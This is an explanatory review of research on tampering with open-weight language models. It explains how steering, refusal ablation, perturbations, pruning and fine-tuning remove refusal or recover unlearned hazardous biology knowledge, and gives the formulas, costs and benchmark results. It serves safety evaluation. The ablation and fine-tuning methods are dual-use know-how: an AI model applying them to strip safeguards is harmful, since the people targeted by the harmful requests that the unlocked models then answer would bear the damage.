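# Activation and Weight Tampering as a Test of Open-Weight Model Safety

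## What tampering attacks are and where steering fits among them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers normally train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and then test that training by sending prompts and reading the replies. Besides sending prompts, anyone with the weights can switch off any content filter that runs alongside the model and change the model itself.

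A tampering attack is an attempt to elicit harmful behaviour by changing a model's weights or internal activations, whereas an input-space attack changes only the input text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluators run tampering attacks themselves to measure how well a model's safeguards hold. Steering, which researchers also use to study models' internal workings, is one of the lightest forms of tampering.

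### Activations and safeguards

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an activation, or hidden state, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but it computes new activations each time. Anyone who downloads a model can edit both its weights and its activations, which users of a hosted chatbot normally can't access directly.

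A safeguard is any training or data choice meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for running tampering attacks on many models, separates refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Ignorance-based safeguards aim to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. Developers can filter the relevant texts out of the training data or apply unlearning afterwards, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge while leaving other abilities intact.

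Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire scientific domain. They report that it does much less for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer.

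The meaning of a tampering result depends on the kind of safeguard. A tester who disables refusal gets useful answers if the model has the relevant knowledge and wrong answers if it doesn't. Unlearning is hard to evaluate with ordinary prompts, because a model that has lost some knowledge and one that has only stopped expressing it can give identical replies. Tampering is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

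### Steering and refusal ablation

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In the notation of Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, slightly simplified, an activation h becomes

h + λv

where v is the steering vector and the number λ sets how strongly, and in which direction, to push. The usual way to obtain v is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The shift applies at every token position. Since the model computes each later token partly from the earlier ones, its effects also feed forward through the text.

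*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this to refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Here, v was the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

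To switch refusal off, they used a different operation, refusal ablation. Let r be the same direction as v, scaled to length one. The activation h then becomes

h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r, so the subtraction removes h's component along r and leaves the rest of h unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

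A two-dimensional example shows how steering and ablation differ. Let r = (1,0), so that the first coordinate stands for refusal and the second for everything else. Suppose harmful requests produce the state (3,1) on average and harmless ones produce (1,1). The difference is (2,0), or 2r. Steering against refusal adds −2r, which turns (3,1) into (1,1) and (1,1) into (−1,1). Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, so both states become (0,1).

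Addition shifts every state equally, so the two requests are still 2 apart and a later layer could still distinguish them. Ablation sets one component to zero whatever its value was, so the requests no longer differ in that component. But neither request started at zero in this example, so ablation moves both outside the model's normal range of activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes more generally that nothing guarantees the ablated state is meaningful. One model in that study, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation. A tester can learn very little about the safeguard from such output.

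Refusal also may not be confined to a single direction. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites later work in which refusal seems to occupy a cone spanning several dimensions ("abliteration" is an informal name for refusal ablation). If so, a model that still refuses after a tester ablates one direction may have refusal stored along others. The result would then be weak evidence of tamper resistance, which is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays useful.

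### Perturbation, pruning and fine-tuning

A latent perturbation also changes activations, but the tester finds the change by optimisation instead of averaging. The tester picks a score, such as the probability of a correct answer, and adjusts the change step by step to raise it, usually under a limit on the change's size. An embedding perturbation does the same to the vectors that enter the first layer, one for each token. This is about as close as tampering comes to prompting, except that the vectors can take any value between the fixed ones in the vocabulary, which are the only ones a real prompt can use.

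Given enough freedom, an optimised perturbation can make a model produce a particular answer even when the model doesn't contain that knowledge, in which case the answer came from the tester. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every attack to be universal, meaning that one perturbation had to work across all the questions and so could not encode the answer to any one of them.

Pruning zeroes the weights that rank lowest on some measure of importance. People routinely prune models to make them smaller, and pruning can also test whether ordinary compression disturbs a safeguard.

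Fine-tuning is further training. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small add-on. The training data may be harmful, such as examples of compliance with harmful requests or texts on a subject that unlearning was meant to remove. Harmless data can also weaken a safeguard, often by accident, when someone adapts a model for an innocent purpose. Harmless data is especially useful for testing unlearning. If a model regains its knowledge of biology after training on text that contains none, the knowledge must still have been in the model.

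| Attack | What it changes | How the tester finds the change | Does it last? | Cost | Adds ability or exposes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, by a fixed shift | Difference between two averages | Only while the extra code runs | Forward passes only | Exposes |
| Refusal ablation | Activations, or the weights that write them | The same difference, scaled to length one | Yes, if written into the weights | Forward passes only | Exposes |
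| Embedding perturbation | Vectors entering the first layer | Optimisation under a size limit | Only while the extra code runs | 600 forward, 600 backward passes | Exposes, if universal |
| Latent perturbation | Activations at a later layer | Optimisation under a size limit | Only while the extra code runs | 600 forward, 600 backward passes | Exposes, if universal |
| Pruning | Weights, by setting some to zero | Importance score | Yes | 224 forward passes | Exposes |
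| Fine-tuning (LoRA or full), harmless data | All weights or an add-on | Training | Yes | 1–16 forward and backward passes | Mostly exposes |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA or full), harmful data | All weights or an add-on | Training | Yes | 1–16 forward and backward passes | Can do either |

The numbers come from Che and colleagues. A forward pass runs the model on some text, and a backward pass computes how to adjust it. The counts are only a rough guide to how much computing each attack takes, because the amount of text per pass varied and the paper's own list of settings includes fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps. Still, the two gradient-guided prompt searches in the same study took far more forward passes, between 2,560 and 25,600. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open how hard it is to get the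 training data.

The entries for steering and ablation are based on work by Arditi and colleagues, whose method needs neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers. The last column is an inference from how each method works, and its categories are not sharply divided. For example, fine-tuning on a large collection of specialist texts might teach a model a science, but fine-tuning on a few examples hardly could.

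### How researchers group the attacks

The table suggests two families of attack, one that changes activations and one that changes weights, and refusal ablation belongs to both. Weight matrices write everything in the residual stream, so if a tester edits those matrices to write nothing along the refusal direction r, the stream never acquires a component along r. Arditi and colleagues proved that this edit gives the same result as ablating the activations at run time.

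*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the two versions have mathematically identical effects but correspond to different threat models: a temporary intervention by whoever is running the model, and a lasting change to the model itself. The lasting change is more worrying in practice because one person can make it and pass the file to others who could not have made it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

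Che and colleagues use the two-family division, calling the families latent space and weight space. Hossain and colleagues call them representation space and weight space, and also distinguish benign from malicious tampering by the intent of the person doing it. That distinction helps in thinking about who might cause harm, but intent can't be determined from a set of weights. A test can vary the data, but someone with bad intentions can use harmless data.

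Casper and colleagues prefer an open list. They include fine-tuning, steering, model editing and pruning, and elsewhere add merging two models, quantization (storing weights at lower precision), backdoor insertion and distillation (training another model to imitate the first). Distillation fits poorly in any scheme based on what the attacker changes, because it leaves the original model alone. An open list accommodates such cases better than a pair of families does, but an evaluator cannot know when the list is complete.

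In principle, steering therefore belongs among the attacks on activations, but it features little in the large comparisons. Neither steering nor refusal ablation was among the six tampering attacks that Che and colleagues ran, or the nine for which Hossain and colleagues report scores. Both groups discuss refusal ablation as related work but use optimised perturbations to represent attacks on activations. Results about those perturbations may not carry over to steering.

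*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, has no entry for steering in its index of attacks or its glossary. It lists "model control" among an attacker's capabilities and defines it as control over a model's parameters. The nearest class of attack is "fine-tuning circumvention", meaning fine-tuning that removes refusal or other safety measures inside the model. Ablation written into the weights would count as model control, though it involves no fine-tuning. The same ablation at run time changes no parameters, so it falls outside the definition of model control, even though the model behaves identically.

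### The case for tampering tests

Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because an untried prompt may produce something worse. Testers cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible strings of just twenty tokens. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

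Che and colleagues answer with an analogy to safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times the load they expect, so that errors in their estimate do not bring it down. An evaluator could similarly subject a model to stresses beyond any prompt. The analogy is helpful but loose. An engineer can state the safety margin as a multiple of the expected load, but fine-tuning is a different kind of stress from a prompt, and there is no common unit for comparing their severity. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two may work through different mechanisms.

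The direct use of tampering tests is to find out what a person with access to the weights could do. That includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one. It also partly includes customers of companies that let users fine-tune a hosted model. Tampering is expected in these cases, so the test hardly needs an analogy to justify it. For this purpose, the result only has to be realistic. A model that complies with harmful requests but is incoherent is little help to anyone, so Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

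Tampering can also be used indirectly, to learn what unknown prompts might do, which also matters for closed models. This use requires the extra assumption that success at tampering is evidence about success at prompting. Che and colleagues offer experimental support for this assumption, while Mishra and colleagues caution against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

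It is tempting to suppose that, if prompt tests give a lower bound, tampering tests give an upper one. They do not, and it helps to write down four quantities:

- P, the worst result found with prompts;
- P*, the worst result that any prompt could produce;
- T, the worst result found with tampering;
- T*, the worst result that any tampering could produce.

P cannot exceed P*, and T cannot exceed T*. P* cannot exceed T* either, because a person able to tamper can also leave the model alone and use the best prompt. But T may be higher or lower than P*. Suppose a prompt search gets a model to 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge and a tampering search gets it to 50%. A prompt that reaches 60% may still exist, so the tampering result is not a safe ceiling, even for prompts. When Che and colleagues describe fine-tuning attacks as conservative estimates of prompt attacks, they are reporting an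 experimental result, not a theorem.

For the direct use, the quantity that matters is T*, and T is again only a lower bound on it. The space of possible tampering is enormous too. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and, above all, data. They add that testing every combination is computationally infeasible, and that safeguards which withstand some attacks fail against others. Hossain and colleagues respond by searching over many configurations of each attack for each model and reporting the worst outcome, which raises T but doesn't show that it has reached T*.

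Results also appear to depend on who runs the search. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. It may exist partly because people testing their own defence have less reason to keep looking for a configuration that breaks it.

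## The 2025 experiment that compared tampering with prompt attacks

Che and colleagues ran prompt attacks and tampering attacks on the same models and compared the results. To learn what tampering reveals about unforeseen prompt attacks, they used five kinds of prompt attack as stand-ins and kept them out of the unlearning training.

### The models and the attacks

Every model in the study was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with eight billion parameters. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to it, each meant to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The methods work differently. For example, representation rerouting (RR) trains the model so that hazardous topics produce activations at right angles to the original ones. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains it to write like someone who doesn't know the subject. Tamper attack resistance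 (TAR) runs simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them.

Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints at even intervals from each method's training and have published all 64 resulting models. They also included a model that the inventors of TAR had already released, which brought the total to 65. For a parallel experiment on refusal, the team used nine existing versions of the same Llama model. Eight, including Meta's original, were meant to refuse harmful requests. The ninth was an "uncensored" version that someone had fine-tuned to comply with any request.

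Two of the prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to search for token strings that raise the score. BEAST searches using the probabilities the model assigns to text, and PAIR has a second language model propose a prompt and revise it. The fifth attack was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods because they consistently failed.

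The six tampering attacks were an embedding perturbation, a latent perturbation, pruning, LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology texts, and full fine-tuning on biology texts. Only the two perturbations attacked activations, so the paper's results don't cover steering or refusal ablation.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Each attack on the unlearned models was meant to raise accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. WMDP-Bio has about 1,300 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that asks which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency. A high score shows that a model has specialist knowledge, but not that it could guide anyone through making a weapon. The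 refusal experiment used StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores how far a reply complies with a harmful request.

Low accuracy on WMDP-Bio is easy to achieve by ruining the model, so Che and colleagues combined it with a measure of general ability:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

Here W is the original model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is its general utility, and W′ and U′ are the same quantities after unlearning. Utility is a weighted average of scores on three benchmarks. MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. The formula gives the original model a score of 0 and gives a score of 1 to a model that guesses on WMDP-Bio but has lost no general utility.

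RR came out best. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Its utility fell from

0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525

to

0.25 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.6425,

a drop of 0.01. The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. This describes the model before anyone attacks it, and a model can score close to 1 with all of its hazardous knowledge still recoverable.

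### What the attacks recovered

The table gives results for the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score from each method. The last three columns show accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
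| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The best tampering attack raised RR's accuracy to 0.66, four points below the original model's. The best of the five prompt attacks raised it by only two points, to 0.28, which is barely better than guessing, so someone who had only the prompt attacks would have concluded that RR worked. Tampering returned ELM, which had almost the same unlearning score as RR, to the original model's accuracy.

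Only TAR held up, at 0.36, but it had lost its fluency. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, near the minimum of 0.1, which lowered its utility by 0.38. Since its WMDP-Bio accuracy had fallen by 0.42, its unlearning score is only (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable for this reason. That may be slightly harsh, because gradient difference left a model that was just as dysfluent, and tampering still took it to 0.67. Something in TAR's training probably did make the knowledge harder to recover, but no developer would accept such a loss of fluency. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about TAR's results. It reports that one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points, while the table implies a maximum of eight. The table may average over runs with different training data.

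Very little training was enough to undo the other methods. A single step of full fine-tuning on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some evidence suggests that this is not limited to Llama. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose WMDP-Bio score RMU had lowered from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the hazardous material raised the score to 62.4%.

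According to the main text of the tampering study, every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. But the appendix lists nine runs on the unlearned models, four of which used 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps. The longer runs may be left over from a 2024 workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, which gave the limit as 50 steps. The one-step result does not depend on these longer runs, though some numbers in the table might.

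Fine-tuning took less computation than BEAST (630 forward passes), PAIR (1,920) and the two gradient-guided searches. Only the handwritten prompt took less, since it needed none. The paper claims more generally that tampering is more efficient than the best prompt attacks, but this is less clear for the embedding and latent perturbations. These needed backward passes as well as forward passes, so they took more computation than BEAST, at least if the passes were of similar length.

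### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge

Feng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the tampering study, doubt that a gain after fine-tuning proves that the model already had the knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on some of a set of questions about 200 invented authors, written after the model was made. Its accuracy improved on the remaining questions, which were about other invented authors it could not have known about. Presumably it had learned some pattern in how the questions or the wrong answers were written.

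The result also depended on how the tester scored an answer. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy if the tester took the most probable letter, A to D, as the model's answer. They recovered much less if the tester compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after one of the two unlearning methods in the experiment.

Prompts can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 optimised tokens carries about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers to 55% of WMDP-Bio. In one test, they overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the benchmark and optimised a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the original model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This may help explain why the best prompt attack in the table above took the unmodified Llama from 0.70 to 0.75 even though no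 one had made it forget anything. The comparison is loose, though, because Che and colleagues built their prompt attacks from 64 held-out questions and not on a model that had memorised the answers.

So part of RR's 40-point gain could come from recovering its skill at multiple-choice tests, but this is very unlikely to explain most of the gain. The tampering attacks added only one point to the original Llama, even though it got 30% of the questions wrong and so had room to improve. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* also describes tests that largely avoid the problem. One uses the years of major events, where learning some dates should not help a model guess others. None of the unlearning techniques in that work removed a significant fraction of the information.

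For an open-weight model, the distinction may not matter much. Someone who gets correct answers after fine-tuning a model on a little harmless biology has no reason to care where the answers came from. The scoring problem is more serious, because someone planning harm needs the model to write out an answer, and WMDP-Bio only tests whether it can pick one from a list.

### From tampering results to untried prompts

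If different attacks exploit the same weaknesses, results from one should help predict results from the others. To test this, Che and colleagues made a grid with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the eleven attacks, and filled it with the gains in WMDP-Bio accuracy. They applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few quantities that reproduce most of the variation in such a grid, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues describe robustness as lying on a "low-dimensional subspace", meaning that a model has closer to three kinds of robustness than eleven.

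This suggests related mechanisms, but the data could fairly easily have produced a low number anyway. Results for the five prompt attacks had correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so those five columns hold little more information than one. The 65 rows are also far from independent, since 64 of them come from eight training runs that the team sampled eight times each. The analysis as described also does not rescale the columns, so the attacks with the largest gains, above all fine-tuning, make up most of the variation. The first component mainly separates the two fine-tuning attacks on biology texts from everything else.

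The same split appears when each tampering attack is compared with each prompt attack. The gentler tampering attacks (the two perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text) tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology texts was a less consistent guide to which models were weak, but the better of its LoRA and full versions matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

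Che and colleagues therefore call fine-tuning a conservative estimate of what prompts could do, meaning that it overstates the model's vulnerability. (One line in the paper says it overestimates robustness, which must be a slip.) For every method except TAR, the best tampering result in the table is between 23 and 40 points above the best prompt result. The two kinds of attack also don't rank the models in the same order. Tampering scored slightly higher on RR than on RMU with latent adversarial training (0.66 versus 0.64), while prompts scored much lower (0.28 versus 0.39). An evaluator can use a tampering result as a cautious upper limit on what prompts could do, but it would be a poor prediction of what they will do.

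A fairer test needs prompts that the people doing the tampering have never seen, so co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute ran the institute's own secret prompt attack, which the other co-authors could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning results still correlated with the attack's success.

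A separate team, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), tested simple rewordings and additions on unlearned models, including some of the 64 published ones, in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. Putting irrelevant text before the question raised the accuracy of an ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.33 to 0.54. The best of the original five prompt attacks had reached only 0.38 with ELM, while tampering had reached 0.71. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different accuracies for ELM before any attack, but it is consistent with fine-tuning giving a conservative upper bound on what prompt attacks can recover. The same additions barely changed the accuracy of RR or PB&J, even though tampering had recovered most of the knowledge from both. A large gain under tampering is therefore not evidence that an easy prompt attack exists.

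Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering helps an evaluator who already has some prompt results. They fitted linear regressions that used a model's results under a handful of attacks to predict its worst result under any of six prompt attacks (the original five and the institute's). To make this realistic, they tested each regression on models from an unlearning method not used to fit it. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them improved the fit from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83.

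The main text reports these figures as r, the correlation, but the appendix plots R², the share of variation explained. If they are correlations, the share explained rose from about 59% to 69%; if they are already R², it rose from 77% to 83%. The gain is modest either way, and the comparison was bound to favour adding tampering: the higher figure is the best result over all combinations of attacks, including those made up of prompts alone, so it could not have been lower than the prompt-only figure. When the team predicted the average prompt attack instead of the worst one, adding tampering results did not consistently help.

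Tampering results largely failed to predict how models would do when the subject matter of the test changed. The UK AI Security Institute has its own evaluation of dangerous biology ability, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlates with it at 0.64. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio did little to predict how models performed on the institute's test, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning were partial exceptions. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without being informative about new tasks. This is a serious limit because evaluators worry about what a model could help someone do, and no single benchmark covers that.

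### The refusal-tuned models

The parallel experiment on refusal gave similar results from much less data. At least one attack overcame refusals in every safety-tuned model, and fine-tuning was among the most effective. It beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which already complied with most harmful requests, so an attack could add little. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but that is close to what one would expect with only nine models, whatever the mechanisms were. The team found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, and attributed this to the small sample.

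The experiment also tested Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success, but this correlation also comes from nine models and deserves as much caution as the earlier lack of correlation. The more interesting result is that tampering did not generally succeed more often than Cascade. Tampering success was an upper limit for the other attacks, which all used a single turn, but that limit may not hold for a skilled conversation.

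In a talk about these results, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for closed models. The reasoning is that if fine-tuning cannot bring out a harmful ability, then prompts almost certainly cannot either. The 64 of 65 result supports this, but only weakly for models that withstand fine-tuning, which are the ones the safety case needs. TAR was the only method that produced any, and its best checkpoint could hardly write, so the experiment has no data on models that are both useful and resistant.

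## Later experiments, and a proof about steering and prompts

Tampering can teach us about prompts only if the two are connected. In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues ruled out one possible connection for steering by proving that, with probability one, no prompt produces the exact activations that steering produces.

### Why no prompt matches a steered state

One could in principle list every possible prompt, but activations can vary continuously, so the states that prompts can reach are scattered points with gaps between them. These gaps don't settle whether prompts alone can reach steered states, because steering also turns each prompt into a single point, and some of those points could coincide with points that unsteered prompts reach.

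A toy model shows why they don't. Suppose it has a single weight θ, one prompt produces the state θ, another produces θ², and steering adds 1. The steered state of the first prompt matches the ordinary state of the second only if

θ² = θ + 1,

which holds for just two values of θ. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being one of them.

In a real model, the squared distance between one prompt's steered state and another prompt's ordinary state is also a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, a random draw of weights has probability zero of making it zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore only had to construct, for any pair of prompts, one set of weights for which the two states differ. Since there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them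 match is still zero. The result covers random steering vectors and the usual vectors computed as the difference between two averages. An adversary could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely diverge at the next.

The proof assumes that the model uses real-analytic activation functions such as GELU, and that its weights were initialized randomly and then trained for a finite number of steps. It also assumes that the prompts used to compute the steering vector vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Taken literally, this last assumption fails for chat models, which wrap every prompt in the same template. The proof probably still holds, because tokens common to both sets should cancel in the subtraction.

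A more serious limit is that the theorem is about exact equality between real numbers and does not account for rounding by computers. It also does not rule out near matches, and would still be true if a prompt came within a millionth of a steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave both questions to future work, though they did find the same pattern in one model with heavily rounded weights.

Their main tests used three chat models of about a billion parameters or fewer, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An inversion algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced a given activation. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, and even the closest candidates produced activations far from the steered ones. Taking the nearest token at each position mostly returned the original prompt,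 which the model answered as it would without steering. This search only considered prompts of the original length, so the team also tried putting up to 64 examples of compliance before the request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

### What the proof leaves open

The experiment with examples supports the theorem, but it also shows that the theorem settles little for an evaluator. The long prompts and the steering vector both got past the model's refusals, although they put it in different internal states, and that difference doesn't matter to someone misusing the model to get an answer.

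In another test in the same paper, Mishra and colleagues forced each model's reply to open as if it had agreed to help. On six of seven models this worked for between 77% and 99.7% of harmful requests, while steering worked for 98% to 100%. On the seventh, a Llama model with latent adversarial training (training under perturbed activations), the forced opening never worked, but steering worked 91% of the time. So a model's failure under steering doesn't by itself show whether text can easily break it too. The figures are rough because the scoring only looked for particular phrases in the replies. Also, not every chat service lets users write the start of a reply, which this attack requires.

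Conversely, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that one can always write a prompt's effect on the reply as a change to the activations. That change depends on the prompt and on every token of the reply so far, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Activation attacks in general can therefore do whatever prompts do, even though a fixed steering vector almost surely doesn't reproduce the effect of any prompt.

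None of this contradicts Che and colleagues, who claimed a statistical link across models, not that prompts and tampering produce the same states. Fine-tuning presumably also creates activations that no prompt to the original model could produce, yet it gave a conservative upper limit on prompt attacks for nearly every model they tested. The theorem does weaken the argument that because steering broke a model, some prompt must be able to do the same. The 2025 correlations don't support that argument, since they don't include steering.

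### Searching for the worst case

Evidence on how much harm tampering with open-weight models can do has grown considerably. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported results for 21 models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They ran nine attacks, of which eight were kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and one was an embedding perturbation. An automated search tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

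StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply was. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that was most effective against it. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of trick found in jailbreak prompts, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. The other harmful fine-tuning attacks were close behind, at 0.76 to 0.82. The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion parameters.

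These scores only count configurations that kept at least 90% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, when the search over full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B maximised harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. The limit would have required about 53%.

The limit doesn't account for damage done by the defence itself. The published TAR model scored 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama, so an attack on TAR only had to preserve about 16%. TAR's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but part of that advantage may exist because TAR is worse at answering anything. A second automated scorer gave lower figures overall and a much better result for TAR, with averages over the malicious attacks of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

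A defence can look effective if it is tested only against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened fine-tuning attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences in the experiment.

Larger models resisted tampering no better than smaller ones in a more limited set of checks, with 30 trials per search. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect size to protect a model.

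### Refusal ablation and repeated tries

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested safeguards against refusal ablation, an attack missing from those results. They focused on TAR and SEAM, two methods built to withstand fine-tuning. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general ability. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, ablation raised the attack success rate from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR. The same Llama model without either safeguard went from 5% to 97%, so SEAM gave almost no protection against this attack.

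Both headline figures come from a generous way of counting. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of each model, with ablations of different strengths in different places, and counted a request as a success if any version answered it. The rate without ablation comes from a single version. If each of 96 versions had an independent 4% chance of answering a request, at least one would answer with probability

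1 − 0.96^96 ≈ 98%.

The judge's mistakes would add up too. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, the measured success rate over 96 tries would be 62% even for a model that never complied. Real errors are not independent, so this overstates the problem, but a judge that is accurate enough for one try may still produce too many false positives over 96.

The paper also reports results with fewer tries, which help separate the strength of the attack from the effect of repeated tries. The table shows success rates on AdvBench.

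| Safeguard | No ablation | One random version | One version chosen in advance | 20 random versions | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 0% | 4% | 84% | 49% | 96% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |

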